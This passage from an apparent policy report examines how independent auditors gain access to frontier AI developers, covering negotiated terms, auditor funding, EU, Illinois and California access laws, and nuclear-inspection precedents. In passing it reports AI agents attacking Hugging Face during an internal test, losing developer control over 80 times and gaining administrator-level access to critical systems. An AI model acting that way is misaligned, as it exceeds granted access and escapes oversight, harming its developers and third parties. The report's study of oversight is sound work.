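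Anthropic's terms changed in the same direction. In September, according to Tom's Guide, it was able to review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text. By 15 October Anthropic had given up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and its practices. OpenAI had told Reuters earlier that week that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, and it had been finalising its contracts by 9 October, so its November terms may not have been a response to Anthropic's. Pressure from a rival may have contributed, but so may the Hugging Face attack and the criticism after the dismissals.

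Anthropic's example had much less effect on access. In the same autumn, METR got general access at Anthropic, but at OpenAI it got access to only a single training run, though it had proposed a much broader survey. METR's skills, funding and reputation were the same in both negotiations, so the difference in access probably reflects what each developer was willing to give. Auditors can cite one developer's generous terms when negotiating with another, but they cannot make the other developer match them.

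### Why a refusal doesn't expose the refuser

Economists have a well-known argument that implies a developer should lose a great deal by refusing an audit. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, about sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it. Applied to AI, the argument starts with developers whose safety practices are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1. Each developer knows the quality of its own practices, and an audit would reveal it exactly and at no cost.

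If developers' quality were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and all of them refused audits, outsiders would expect each to have average quality, 0.5. Any developer above 0.5 would then gain by letting an auditor in. The average among the rest would fall to 0.25, so every developer above 0.25 would want an audit too. The same reasoning applies at 0.125 and so on down, until only the very worst developer has no reason to accept one. Outsiders could therefore treat any refusal as a sign of the worst possible practices.

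In 1985, Ronald Dye showed why this process can stop partway. In his model, some company managers have no information to disclose, and investors can't tell them from managers hiding bad news. Similarly, if some developers keep auditors out for real security reasons that outsiders can't verify, outsiders can't assume the worst about every developer that refuses audits.

Suppose a share *q* of developers can't open, whatever their quality. Of the rest, those with quality below some level *x* choose to stay closed. The closed group therefore contains the share *q*, with average quality 1/2, and a further share (1 − *q*)*x*, with average quality *x*/2. A developer at exactly *x* must do equally well either way, so *x* has to equal the average quality of the closed group:

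*x* = [*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*x*²/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*x*].

Multiplying out gives

(1 − *q*)*x*² + 2*qx* − *q* = 0,

and the solution between 0 and 1 is *x* = √*q*/(1 + √*q*). The total share of developers that stay closed is simply √*q*.

| Developers with a good reason (*q*) | Quality below which others stay closed (*x*) | All closed developers | Closed without a good reason | Their share of the closed group |
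|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% | None |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 9% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 32% | 22% | 68% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 21% | 29% |

If one developer in a hundred has a good reason to stay closed, nine bad developers can stay closed too by using the same excuse. Cutting *q*, the share of developers with a good reason, from 50% to 10% hardly changes the share that are hiding something. But it makes a refusal much more suspicious, because most closed developers are then hiding something. Hiding also hurts a developer's reputation more, since outsiders will assume its quality is 0.24 instead of 0.41.

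Outsiders also underrate honest developers that can't give auditors access. With *q* at 10%, they will rate such a developer at only 0.24 when its true quality is 0.9. It should want to prove that its reason is real, perhaps by letting an independent security expert check it, or to build a secure room so that the reason no longer applies. A developer with poor practices would rather its excuse stayed plausible.

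A real refusal reveals even less about a developer's quality than the model implies. Audits take developers' time and expose their secrets, and if that burden equals 0.1 on the quality scale, developers with quality below 0.2 will refuse even when no developer has a good excuse. Developers also don't fully know their own quality, as the Hugging Face attack showed. And a developer can show auditors only its best work and call the result an audit.

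Outsiders also have to notice the refusal and act on it. xAI, for instance, stayed out of METR's Frontier Risk Report and still signed the White House Accord a few months later, alongside the four companies that took part. METR's reluctance to compare companies probably helped persuade them to take part, but it made it easier to overlook who was missing. If refusing has such minor consequences for a developer, then under the inspection model described earlier, the threat of a visit won't deter cheating.

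### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that doesn't need a developer's money can risk annoying it. METR could lose a developer's goodwill without having to lay off staff, because it accepts no payment for its assessments and relies on donations. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. CNBC puts its total contributions for 2024 at $13.6 million, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because donors may pay commitments over several years.

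METR has disclosed several limits on its independence. It works from Constellation, a research centre it shares with some AI company staff, and some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it says that access to non-public models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Any auditor whose research depends on access to future models has a similar incentive.

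METR's rules on donations are less clear. In an undated forum post, Elizabeth Barnes, who leads METR, wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, but would exclude senior decision-makers and keep such donations below half its funding. NPR later reported that METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. The policy may have changed since the post, or "payment" may not include donations. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's own disclosures support part of what he says about staff, but AFP gives no details about the investors. A complete list of large donors and their stakes in AI companies would help outsiders judge the criticism.

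Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture's Faculty business directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Since December 2025, the two companies have also run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products to other businesses. A report that made those products look dangerous could hurt Accenture's own sales.

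NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this potential conflict. The case for choosing Accenture is that it can hire far more people than METR, knows how businesses use AI, and is too large to depend on Anthropic's audit fees. Anthropic says it chose direct funding because the work was urgent, and that money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. But despite its size, Accenture still has an interest in the joint business. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its books, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed.

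On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published the open letter mentioned earlier. Besides its demands on access and publication, the letter sets three conditions for an evaluator's independence, according to AFP: a frontier developer should not own or govern the evaluator, the two should not have "other significant commercial business", and no payment or reward should depend on the findings.

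The letter doesn't forbid developers from paying their auditors, so Anthropic's direct funding of Faculty could meet the third condition. The joint business group seems to break the second condition, unless it is too small to count as "significant". METR meets the second condition more easily, but its free access to models might not meet the third. If a company quietly ended that access after a harsh report, the reward would have depended on the findings, even if the contract said otherwise.

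### Proposals for pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They calculated in 2025 that this would be about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company, roughly what large US companies pay to have their accounts audited. An independent non-profit would run the fund, rotate assessors after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. Companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

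A fund of $10 million a year would pay for 17 to 33 of the most basic audits (AAL-1) at the costs Brundage and colleagues estimate, so money needn't be the main obstacle. A fund would also make it harder for a developer to reward a lenient auditor with more work. But Brundage and colleagues want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start the fund and provide its first money, so developers could influence its rules from the beginning. Unless the law required contributions, a company could also stop paying after a bad report.

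Pooled funding would not guarantee auditors access. A developer could pay its share every year and still refuse the auditor the fund had chosen, or admit them for only a week. The fund would need an agreement that makes access a condition of membership and has an outsider decide disputes. Freedman argues for government oversight because auditors that depend on developers for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

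### What auditors can do for themselves

The mildest thing auditors can do is agree on minimum terms, though so far these have done more to expose poor conditions than to prevent them. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio used AEF-1 to report how little time it had with Astra, but didn't get more time as a result.

Publishing detailed demands early has worked a little better. METR had already described the broad alignment assessment it wanted, so readers could see how much narrower OpenAI's pilot was. METR also proposed better reporting rules on 14 October, and the terms Anthropic announced the next day matched some of them. Anthropic must have negotiated those terms beforehand, so it can't have agreed to them because METR published its demands, but METR may well have persuaded it by making the same demands in private.

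Joint refusal would put more pressure on a developer. If all the qualified groups turned down work that came with a publication veto, the developer would have to drop the veto, use an unqualified auditor or go without an audit. The researchers who signed the open letter set out minimum conditions, but this did not commit their employers to refuse work that falls short, and there has been no well-known joint refusal. A joint refusal would also be hard to maintain. If five groups could each do the work and each independently had a 90% chance of holding out, there would be a 41% chance that at least one gave in.

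Competition law could also be a problem for auditors who jointly refuse contracts. In 1990, the US Supreme Court ruled against defence lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their pay. Courts might be more lenient with auditors who demanded independence instead of higher fees, but a small non-profit may not want to pay for the lawsuit. The legal risk would be lower if each group published its own conditions and decided separately whether to accept a contract.

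An auditor can also withdraw and publicly explain why. This gives outsiders more information than a developer's silence, because it shows that an expert group found the terms unacceptable. There is no well-known case of a major auditor publicly leaving a frontier developer over access in 2025 or 2026. SecureBio continued its assessment of Astra with a narrower scope, and METR published its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, noting that OpenAI had required approval. These choices are understandable, since a limited test can still reveal a danger, but they also give developers reason to expect that auditors will accept poor terms.

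METR is probably in the best position to walk away. It has funding that doesn't come from developers' fees, and it could still study Anthropic if it left OpenAI. If OpenAI offers too little in the talks over their second assessment, METR could decline and publish both its request and OpenAI's answer.

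## What the law obliges a developer to open

METR can decline a poor offer from OpenAI, but it can't make OpenAI open its files. A law can, although AI laws differ greatly in what they require. A duty to be audited requires a company to hire an auditor, but the company could do so every year and still withhold the most important records. A right of access lets a particular body demand certain material. A right of entry lets officials enter the company's premises and inspect them directly.

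None of the AI laws described below lets an outside auditor sue a developer that denies it access. Where a remedy exists, it belongs to a public authority, which may decide not to use it.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest access powers of any AI law discussed here. They cover providers of general-purpose models, meaning companies that put such models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Commission exercises these powers mainly through its AI Office.

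Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can do this, after consulting a board of member states, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation but isn't required. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply, reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market.

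A request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for refusing, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

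A provider can't refuse simply because the material is a trade secret. Article 78 instead requires the Commission to keep trade secrets confidential. Legal privilege probably still applies, though perhaps less widely than in the United States, since the EU's courts have refused to protect advice from in-house lawyers in competition cases. A provider can challenge the Commission's decision in court, but it must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision.

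These powers have two gaps. Articles 91 to 93 don't let officials enter and search a developer's offices, as the Commission can in competition cases, so a provider willing to pay the fine can keep them out. The Act also excludes some models that a company uses purely for internal processes. This exclusion could matter a great deal, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The Commission would have a better claim to evidence of the attack if OpenAI later sold the same model in Europe.

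### The access rules adopted in July

Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another, "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In spring 2026, the Commission published a draft regulation that spelled out what those other means could be. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that the draft listed model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and all levels of access that the provider gives its own employees.

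The Commission adopted the rules on 20 July with all those items still in place. They took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the adopted text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), each decision must specify the access required, and that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The Commission can set minimum technical standards, including how fast the model must respond. The provider must not impose constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation, so it couldn't grant access but limit the Commission to a few queries an hour.

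The EU can already demand a form of the employee-level access that Anthropic gives METR voluntarily. Article 92 is narrower in one respect, because it covers access to a model and doesn't expressly let the Commission's experts question staff or read their messages. The Commission could request some of those messages under Article 91, but it would have to know what to ask for.

Two industry groups objected to much of the draft but got little of what they asked for. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer and internet companies, called the access "unlimited" and wanted the regulation to treat it as a last resort. BSA (2026), a software association, wanted to remove weights, source code and employee-level access from the draft. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, supported the broad powers.

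| What the industry groups asked for | What the adopted regulation does |
|---|---|
| Remove source code, weights and employee-level access | Keeps all three |
| Let the Commission inspect the system's state but not modify it | Lets it do both |
| Remove the power to switch off the provider's logging | Keeps it, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require |
| Limit infrastructure access to what the provider owns or controls | Sets no such limit |
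| Require a dialogue with the provider before any access request | Leaves the dialogue optional |
| Let providers formally object to an expert | Lets them submit "reasoned observations" |
| Remove the power to order urgent interim measures | Keeps it |
| Give providers at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings | Gives at least 21 days; the draft gave 14 |

CCIA Europe's argument that the Commission should evaluate a model only as a last resort fits just one of the two grounds for evaluation in Article 92. To check compliance, the Commission must first find that the information it has gathered is insufficient, but it doesn't have to do so to investigate a systemic risk.

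The industry groups have a stronger case on logging. Without logs, a developer can't check whether an expert used the access only for the evaluation, and would find it harder to trace a leak. But a developer that can see every query can work out what the Commission suspects, and might fix that one fault before the evaluation ends. BSA suggested a logging protocol that both sides agree on. The adopted text would allow an independent party to keep the logs sealed until the evaluation was over, which would meet both concerns.

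BSA was also right that a developer may be unable to open infrastructure it doesn't own. Many models run on other companies' cloud services, and thousands of outsiders may run a model whose weights are public. The regulation places the duty on the provider, so a provider in this position would presumably have to show that it couldn't do what the Commission asked. BSA's proposal that the Commission deal directly with the hosting company seems more practical.

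OpenAI is a member of BSA, which made its request about employee-level access five months before Altman promised much the same access to outside evaluators. A trade association doesn't speak for each member on every point, and a company can sensibly offer a chosen auditor more than it wants a regulator to be able to demand. But the contrast suggests that part of the objection is about who controls the access, since the security risks are similar either way.

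### Who does the Commission's work

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission, not the provider, chooses them, and it can do so through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. An organisation such as Apollo could in principle gain access to OpenAI's systems this way, under the Commission's authority, but it would have no right to demand access for itself.

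The independence rules could make such an appointment difficult. The Commission must consider any contract an expert has had with the provider, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo and Transluce all worked with frontier developers in 2026. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, and treating it as a ban would be a mistake because few other groups have comparable experience.

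CCIA Europe worried that experts would carry secrets between rivals, and wanted stricter vetting and a duty to delete data afterwards. The adopted rules require experts to commit to confidentiality and maintain security protocols. They also let the Commission dismiss an expert if the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. This high standard should stop providers from using objections to delay an evaluation or remove a critic.

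The interim measures that CCIA Europe opposed could make refusing access riskier for a developer. The Commission can order them before it opens formal proceedings, and they can include keeping a model off the market. CCIA Europe argues that the AI Act allows such orders only for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, and not for the models inside them. A court may have to settle this. Even if the orders can cover models, refusing access would not be enough to justify one, because the Commission must also show an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage.

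### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders test a model with systemic risk before its release, in addition to their own tests, and to give those evaluators "appropriate" access. A signatory can skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

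The second exception is understandable, given how few evaluators there are. But a qualified evaluator must have suitable security and agree to protect confidential information, and the developer writes the contract. If every good evaluator rejected a publication veto, the developer might report that it had found nobody. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the terms the developer offered as well as the list of groups it approached.

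After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. BSA points out that signatories can provide this access through an API, on their own premises or on secure hardware, so the Code doesn't require them to hand over weights.

Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign the Code. The AI Act still requires a company that hasn't signed to evaluate its models, but doesn't expressly require it to use outside evaluators. A signatory that breaks the Code weakens its easiest argument that it complies with the Act. An evaluator turned away by a signatory can complain to the AI Office, but can't enforce the Code against the company.

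### Illinois: a duty to be audited

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The 2028 start date gives auditors about a year and a half to build up staff and expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

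The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. It is unclear whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would count as such an interest, because someone could argue that Accenture has an interest in the joint sales but not in Anthropic itself.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and may forbid copying, removing documents or taking notes. Restrictions on notes could badly hamper an auditor who has to compare thousands of log entries, so the auditor would want to settle them before signing.

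What is "reasonably necessary" depends on what the audit covers, which is one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on new models. The framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, which could give an auditor good grounds to ask for monitoring logs. But the developer writes the framework, so it decides which promises the auditor will check. The required audit does not cover the duty to report serious incidents, which is in a different section.

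The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the requirements, assess the company's internal controls and list the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. The law doesn't expressly require a list of what the developer refused to show. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The Illinois Attorney General also has a right to the report, but only "with redactions", so state officials may learn little more from it than the public does unless they obtain the full text through an investigation.

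If a developer refuses an auditor's request for its June monitoring logs on the grounds that they aren't reasonably necessary, the auditor can report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, or it can resign. It can't sue, because the Act bars private lawsuits. Under the Illinois bill as engrossed, before final passage, the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a company that fails to have the required audit, but it lists no penalty for denying an auditor access. The Attorney General could reasonably argue that an audit without the necessary materials isn't the audit the law requires, but no court has tested that reading.

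The Illinois penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same limits for the signed Act. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million. In the inspection model described earlier, a dishonest developer is better off keeping auditors out if it loses little by refusing. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt a large developer more than the Illinois penalty.

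The same bill protects employees responsible for handling safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention the independent auditor, so employees who report to the auditor instead may not be protected. An engineer with doubts about a monitor would be safer calling the Attorney General's hotline. Adding auditors to the list of recipients would be a simple improvement.

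### California, New York and Congress

California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that neither law requires independent audits. A developer could therefore in principle comply with either by describing very little outside assessment.

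In September 2026, California passed two further laws about auditors. SB 813 requires the state to set rules by 1 January 2028 for independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and conduct, CIO Dive reports. An earlier version of AB 1405 banned auditors from retaliating against employees who report them, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The two laws may make it easier to find a trustworthy auditor, but neither requires developers to give one access.

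Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Amendments in August made it clear that no developer has to undergo an audit to operate in California, according to BSA, which still considered the bill premature. Under an early version, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. That presumption would have given developers a strong incentive to open up, but it could also have protected a careless developer that had found a lenient certifier. Without it, a developer gains little legally from volunteering.

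Auditors can't rely on private lawsuits in New York or California. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York's law expressly rules them out and California's leaves penalties to the Attorney General, although employees in California can sue over retaliation.

Congress is considering a national duty in the FRONTIER Act, described earlier. A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that large developers hire for their audits (DLA Piper, 2026). Licensing could keep out incompetent auditors, but it wouldn't give auditors access to a developer's files unless the law also specified what the developer had to show and who could enforce it. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal law required equivalent audits.

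### Investigations and lawsuits

Regulators can use general consumer-protection law to obtain material that the audit laws don't cover. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive and anticompetitive business practices, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to comply, and defying that order would be contempt. The FTC can use these powers without a special AI law, but only in a legitimate investigation into something it regulates, such as misleading claims about safety.

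California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody has separately confirmed 80 attacks. The complaint also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

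A law officer obtained a company-wide count of incidents in the same autumn that OpenAI agreed to four pilots with no standing right to investigate incidents. It isn't clear whether OpenAI gave the count in response to the subpoena or volunteered it. Either way, the officer's office could compel an answer, which may be why OpenAI was so forthcoming.

California's lawsuit claims that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by testing, without proper safeguards, models it knew to be dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state relies on its law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance law. Bonta says in the complaint that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging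 Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

If the case goes ahead, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. OpenAI can object that a log is secret or privileged, but a judge rules on the objection. The judge can also let the state's lawyers and experts see a trade secret while keeping it from the public, which removes much of the reason for refusing outright. Apollo can ask for the same log, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

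The total penalty is hard to predict because California courts can count violations by the number of people a company misled. The state is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant, but counting the people misled could produce a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order changing the company's practices. That order could require regular outside inspections, which OpenAI could end only with the court's permission.

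A subpoena is currently the most reliable way for anyone in the United States to get a frontier developer's records without its consent, but lawsuits are a poor substitute for regular audits. They usually begin after something has gone wrong, they can take years, and the public may never see the best evidence. Lawyers for the state look for proof of a violation, while an auditor should also report when a safeguard works. A developer facing a lawsuit may also keep fewer written records.

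### Testing by agreement with governments

The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory power to demand access to a model. The government said in 2024 that it would seek legislation on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026. When the institute couldn't properly test the final version of GPT-5.5, it had no legal way to insist on doing so. Other British regulators do have powers of entry. The data-protection regulator, for instance, can require a company to admit officers to inspect its handling of personal data, but it can't use that power to find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

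In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also relies on agreements. Its predecessor signed the first ones with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI now have agreements too. A 2023 executive order by President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report the results of their safety tests, but it didn't give officials a right to test the models themselves. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

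A company that depends on federal contracts or export licences may not feel free to refuse, whatever an agreement says. But this pressure depends on the administration of the day, and an official who wants good relations with the industry may never apply it. A bill published by the Illinois General Assembly would give developers a legal reason to sign a testing agreement and keep it in force. It would treat a developer as having met one of the bill's requirements if the developer had an adequate safety protocol and let a federal agency test its frontier models.

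| Regime | Who can demand access, and when | To what | Who does the work | What the developer may withhold | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, if information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risk | Information and the model, up to weights and employee-level access | AI Office or experts it appoints | Probably privileged legal advice | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
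| EU Code of Practice | Nobody outside; signatories invite evaluators before and after release | "Appropriate" access to the model | Evaluators the developer finds | Weights | A weaker claim to comply with the Act |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The auditor the developer hires, every year | "Reasonably necessary" materials | That auditor | Whatever isn't reasonably necessary | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, if there is no valid audit |
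| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Whatever the developer offers | Listed or registered auditors | Anything | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | No auditor | Published framework and incident reports | The developer | Anything the Act doesn't make it report | No penalty for refusing an audit |
| FTC or state investigation | The agency, on suspicion of a violation | Relevant records and testimony | Government lawyers and their experts | Privileged material | A court order, then contempt |
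| UK and US testing agreements | Nobody; the agreement sets the terms | What the agreement covers | Government testers | Anything outside the agreement | No legal penalty |

### The arguments over mandatory access

#### Searches without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, so it would limit any law that let inspectors into a developer's offices. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that federal workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the employer won't let them in. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that punished hotels for refusing to show the police their guest records on the spot, because the hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first.

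The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *Patel* it counted only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running scrapyards for cars. The exception rests partly on a history of close regulation, and few laws have regulated frontier AI so far, so a government might not succeed by arguing that frontier AI is at least as dangerous as a scrapyard.

These rulings still allow compulsory audits. Under *Barlow's*, an inspector can get a warrant by showing that a neutral plan selected the company, such as a random draw among all large developers. The inspector doesn't need evidence that the company broke the law, and can often get the warrant without telling the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise. A law can also require a company to hand over records by a certain date if the company has a chance to object before it is punished. For AI, such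 a law should forbid deleting the records while the objection is pending.

An audit required by law could still count as a government search under the Fourth Amendment, even if a private auditor conducts it. In 1989, the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules had required or strongly encouraged them. Illinois's audit requirement is less vulnerable to a Fourth Amendment challenge than surprise inspections would be, because the developer chooses its auditor, knows when the audit is coming and can control how the auditor handles its secrets.

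A developer might also argue that having to publish an audit violates its freedom of speech. In 2024, a federal appeals court sided with X against parts of a California law that required social-media companies to report on how they moderated content. An audit of whether a company followed its own safety rules is more factual than those reports, which concerned opinions on controversial subjects such as hate speech. If a court struck down compulsory publication, a legislature could still require developers to send the audit report to a regulator.

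#### Capture

Critics worry that compulsory audits would become a profitable routine in which a developer hires a lenient auditor and then says it has passed an audit required by law. Illinois is exposed to this problem because it lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat normally did.

Illinois's conflict-of-interest rules and partial publication should help, but auditors will still want to be hired again next year. The Commission's power to appoint its own experts is a better answer. However, officials may hope for jobs in the industry or want to protect European companies, and a reluctant regulator could leave its powers unused. The law could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to publish how many evaluations it opens and which developers refuse access.

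#### Cost

Compulsory audits require money and staff, and both are a greater burden for a small company. The Illinois revenue threshold largely addresses the financial burden. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most basic audit (AAL-1) costs up to about $600,000, or 0.12% of revenue for a company just large enough for the law to cover. Even a $5 million audit would cost that company 1% of its revenue, and the expense would be negligible for the largest developers.

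The shortage of skilled auditors is harder to solve. If several states each required a different audit, the same few experts would spend their time checking similar paperwork for each. BSA called California's state-specific system premature, and the risk of duplicated work is a good reason for states to accept one another's audits. The shortage is a weaker reason to have no audit requirement at all, because auditing firms have little incentive to train people for work that developers can refuse. Illinois's delay until 2028 is a sensible compromise, although frontier AI could change a lot before then.

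#### Security

BSA argues that compulsory access to weights contradicts the rules that require developers to guard them. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that catalogued 38 ways attackers might steal a model's weights. A government agency that evaluates several companies would be an attractive target. BSA also worries that if Brussels can demand weights, a government with weaker courts or hostile aims may demand them too.

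The regulation lets the Commission demand access to weights but doesn't require it to take a copy. BSA itself recommends secure environments that keep the weights in the developer's custody, and says the AI Office could meet its objectives that way. The Commission could resolve much of the disagreement by promising to use such an environment whenever it would allow an adequate evaluation, and to give written reasons when it wouldn't.

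The precedent argument is less persuasive. A hostile government doesn't need an EU regulation as an excuse to demand a model, and the developer can respond by leaving that country's market. Leaving the EU would cost a developer far more, so the Commission's demand is harder to refuse. For the same reason, a serious leak from a Commission evaluation would do unusual damage to both the developer and the case for compulsory access elsewhere.

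## What happened when inspectors were refused in other fields

No regulator is publicly known to have punished a frontier AI developer for refusing inspectors, so nobody knows whether the fines in the new AI laws would make developers admit them. Other fields have a longer record. In the six cases below, a government or company refused inspectors who had a legal right of access. The main points to compare are how serious the consequences of refusing were and whether the inspectors regained access.

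### Nuclear safeguards in North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. A 1992 agreement let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check its declared nuclear material and request special inspections elsewhere. Their measurements suggested North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993, the IAEA asked to see two sites at Yongbyon that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and gave notice in March that it would leave the treaty.

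The IAEA reported North Korea to the UN Security Council within weeks of being refused inspections, but the Council imposed no sanctions. Instead, North Korea agreed with the United States in October 1994 to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors could monitor the freeze but would have to wait years for the full inspections they wanted.

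That deal collapsed in late 2002. The United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil deliveries stopped. In December, North Korea said it had to restart its reactor for electricity, removed the IAEA's seals and cameras, and ordered the inspectors out. They left on 31 December. The Security Council imposed its first broad sanctions more than three years and nine months later, on 14 October 2006, because North Korea had just tested a nuclear weapon. Inspectors returned in July 2007 under another deal, but North Korea expelled them in April 2009 after the Council condemned a rocket launch, and they have not been back.

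Iran has reduced nuclear inspectors' access in steps, usually in response to pressure. In February 2021, citing renewed US sanctions, it stopped applying a protocol that had let the IAEA visit undeclared places. In June 2022, it removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras after the agency's board criticised it.

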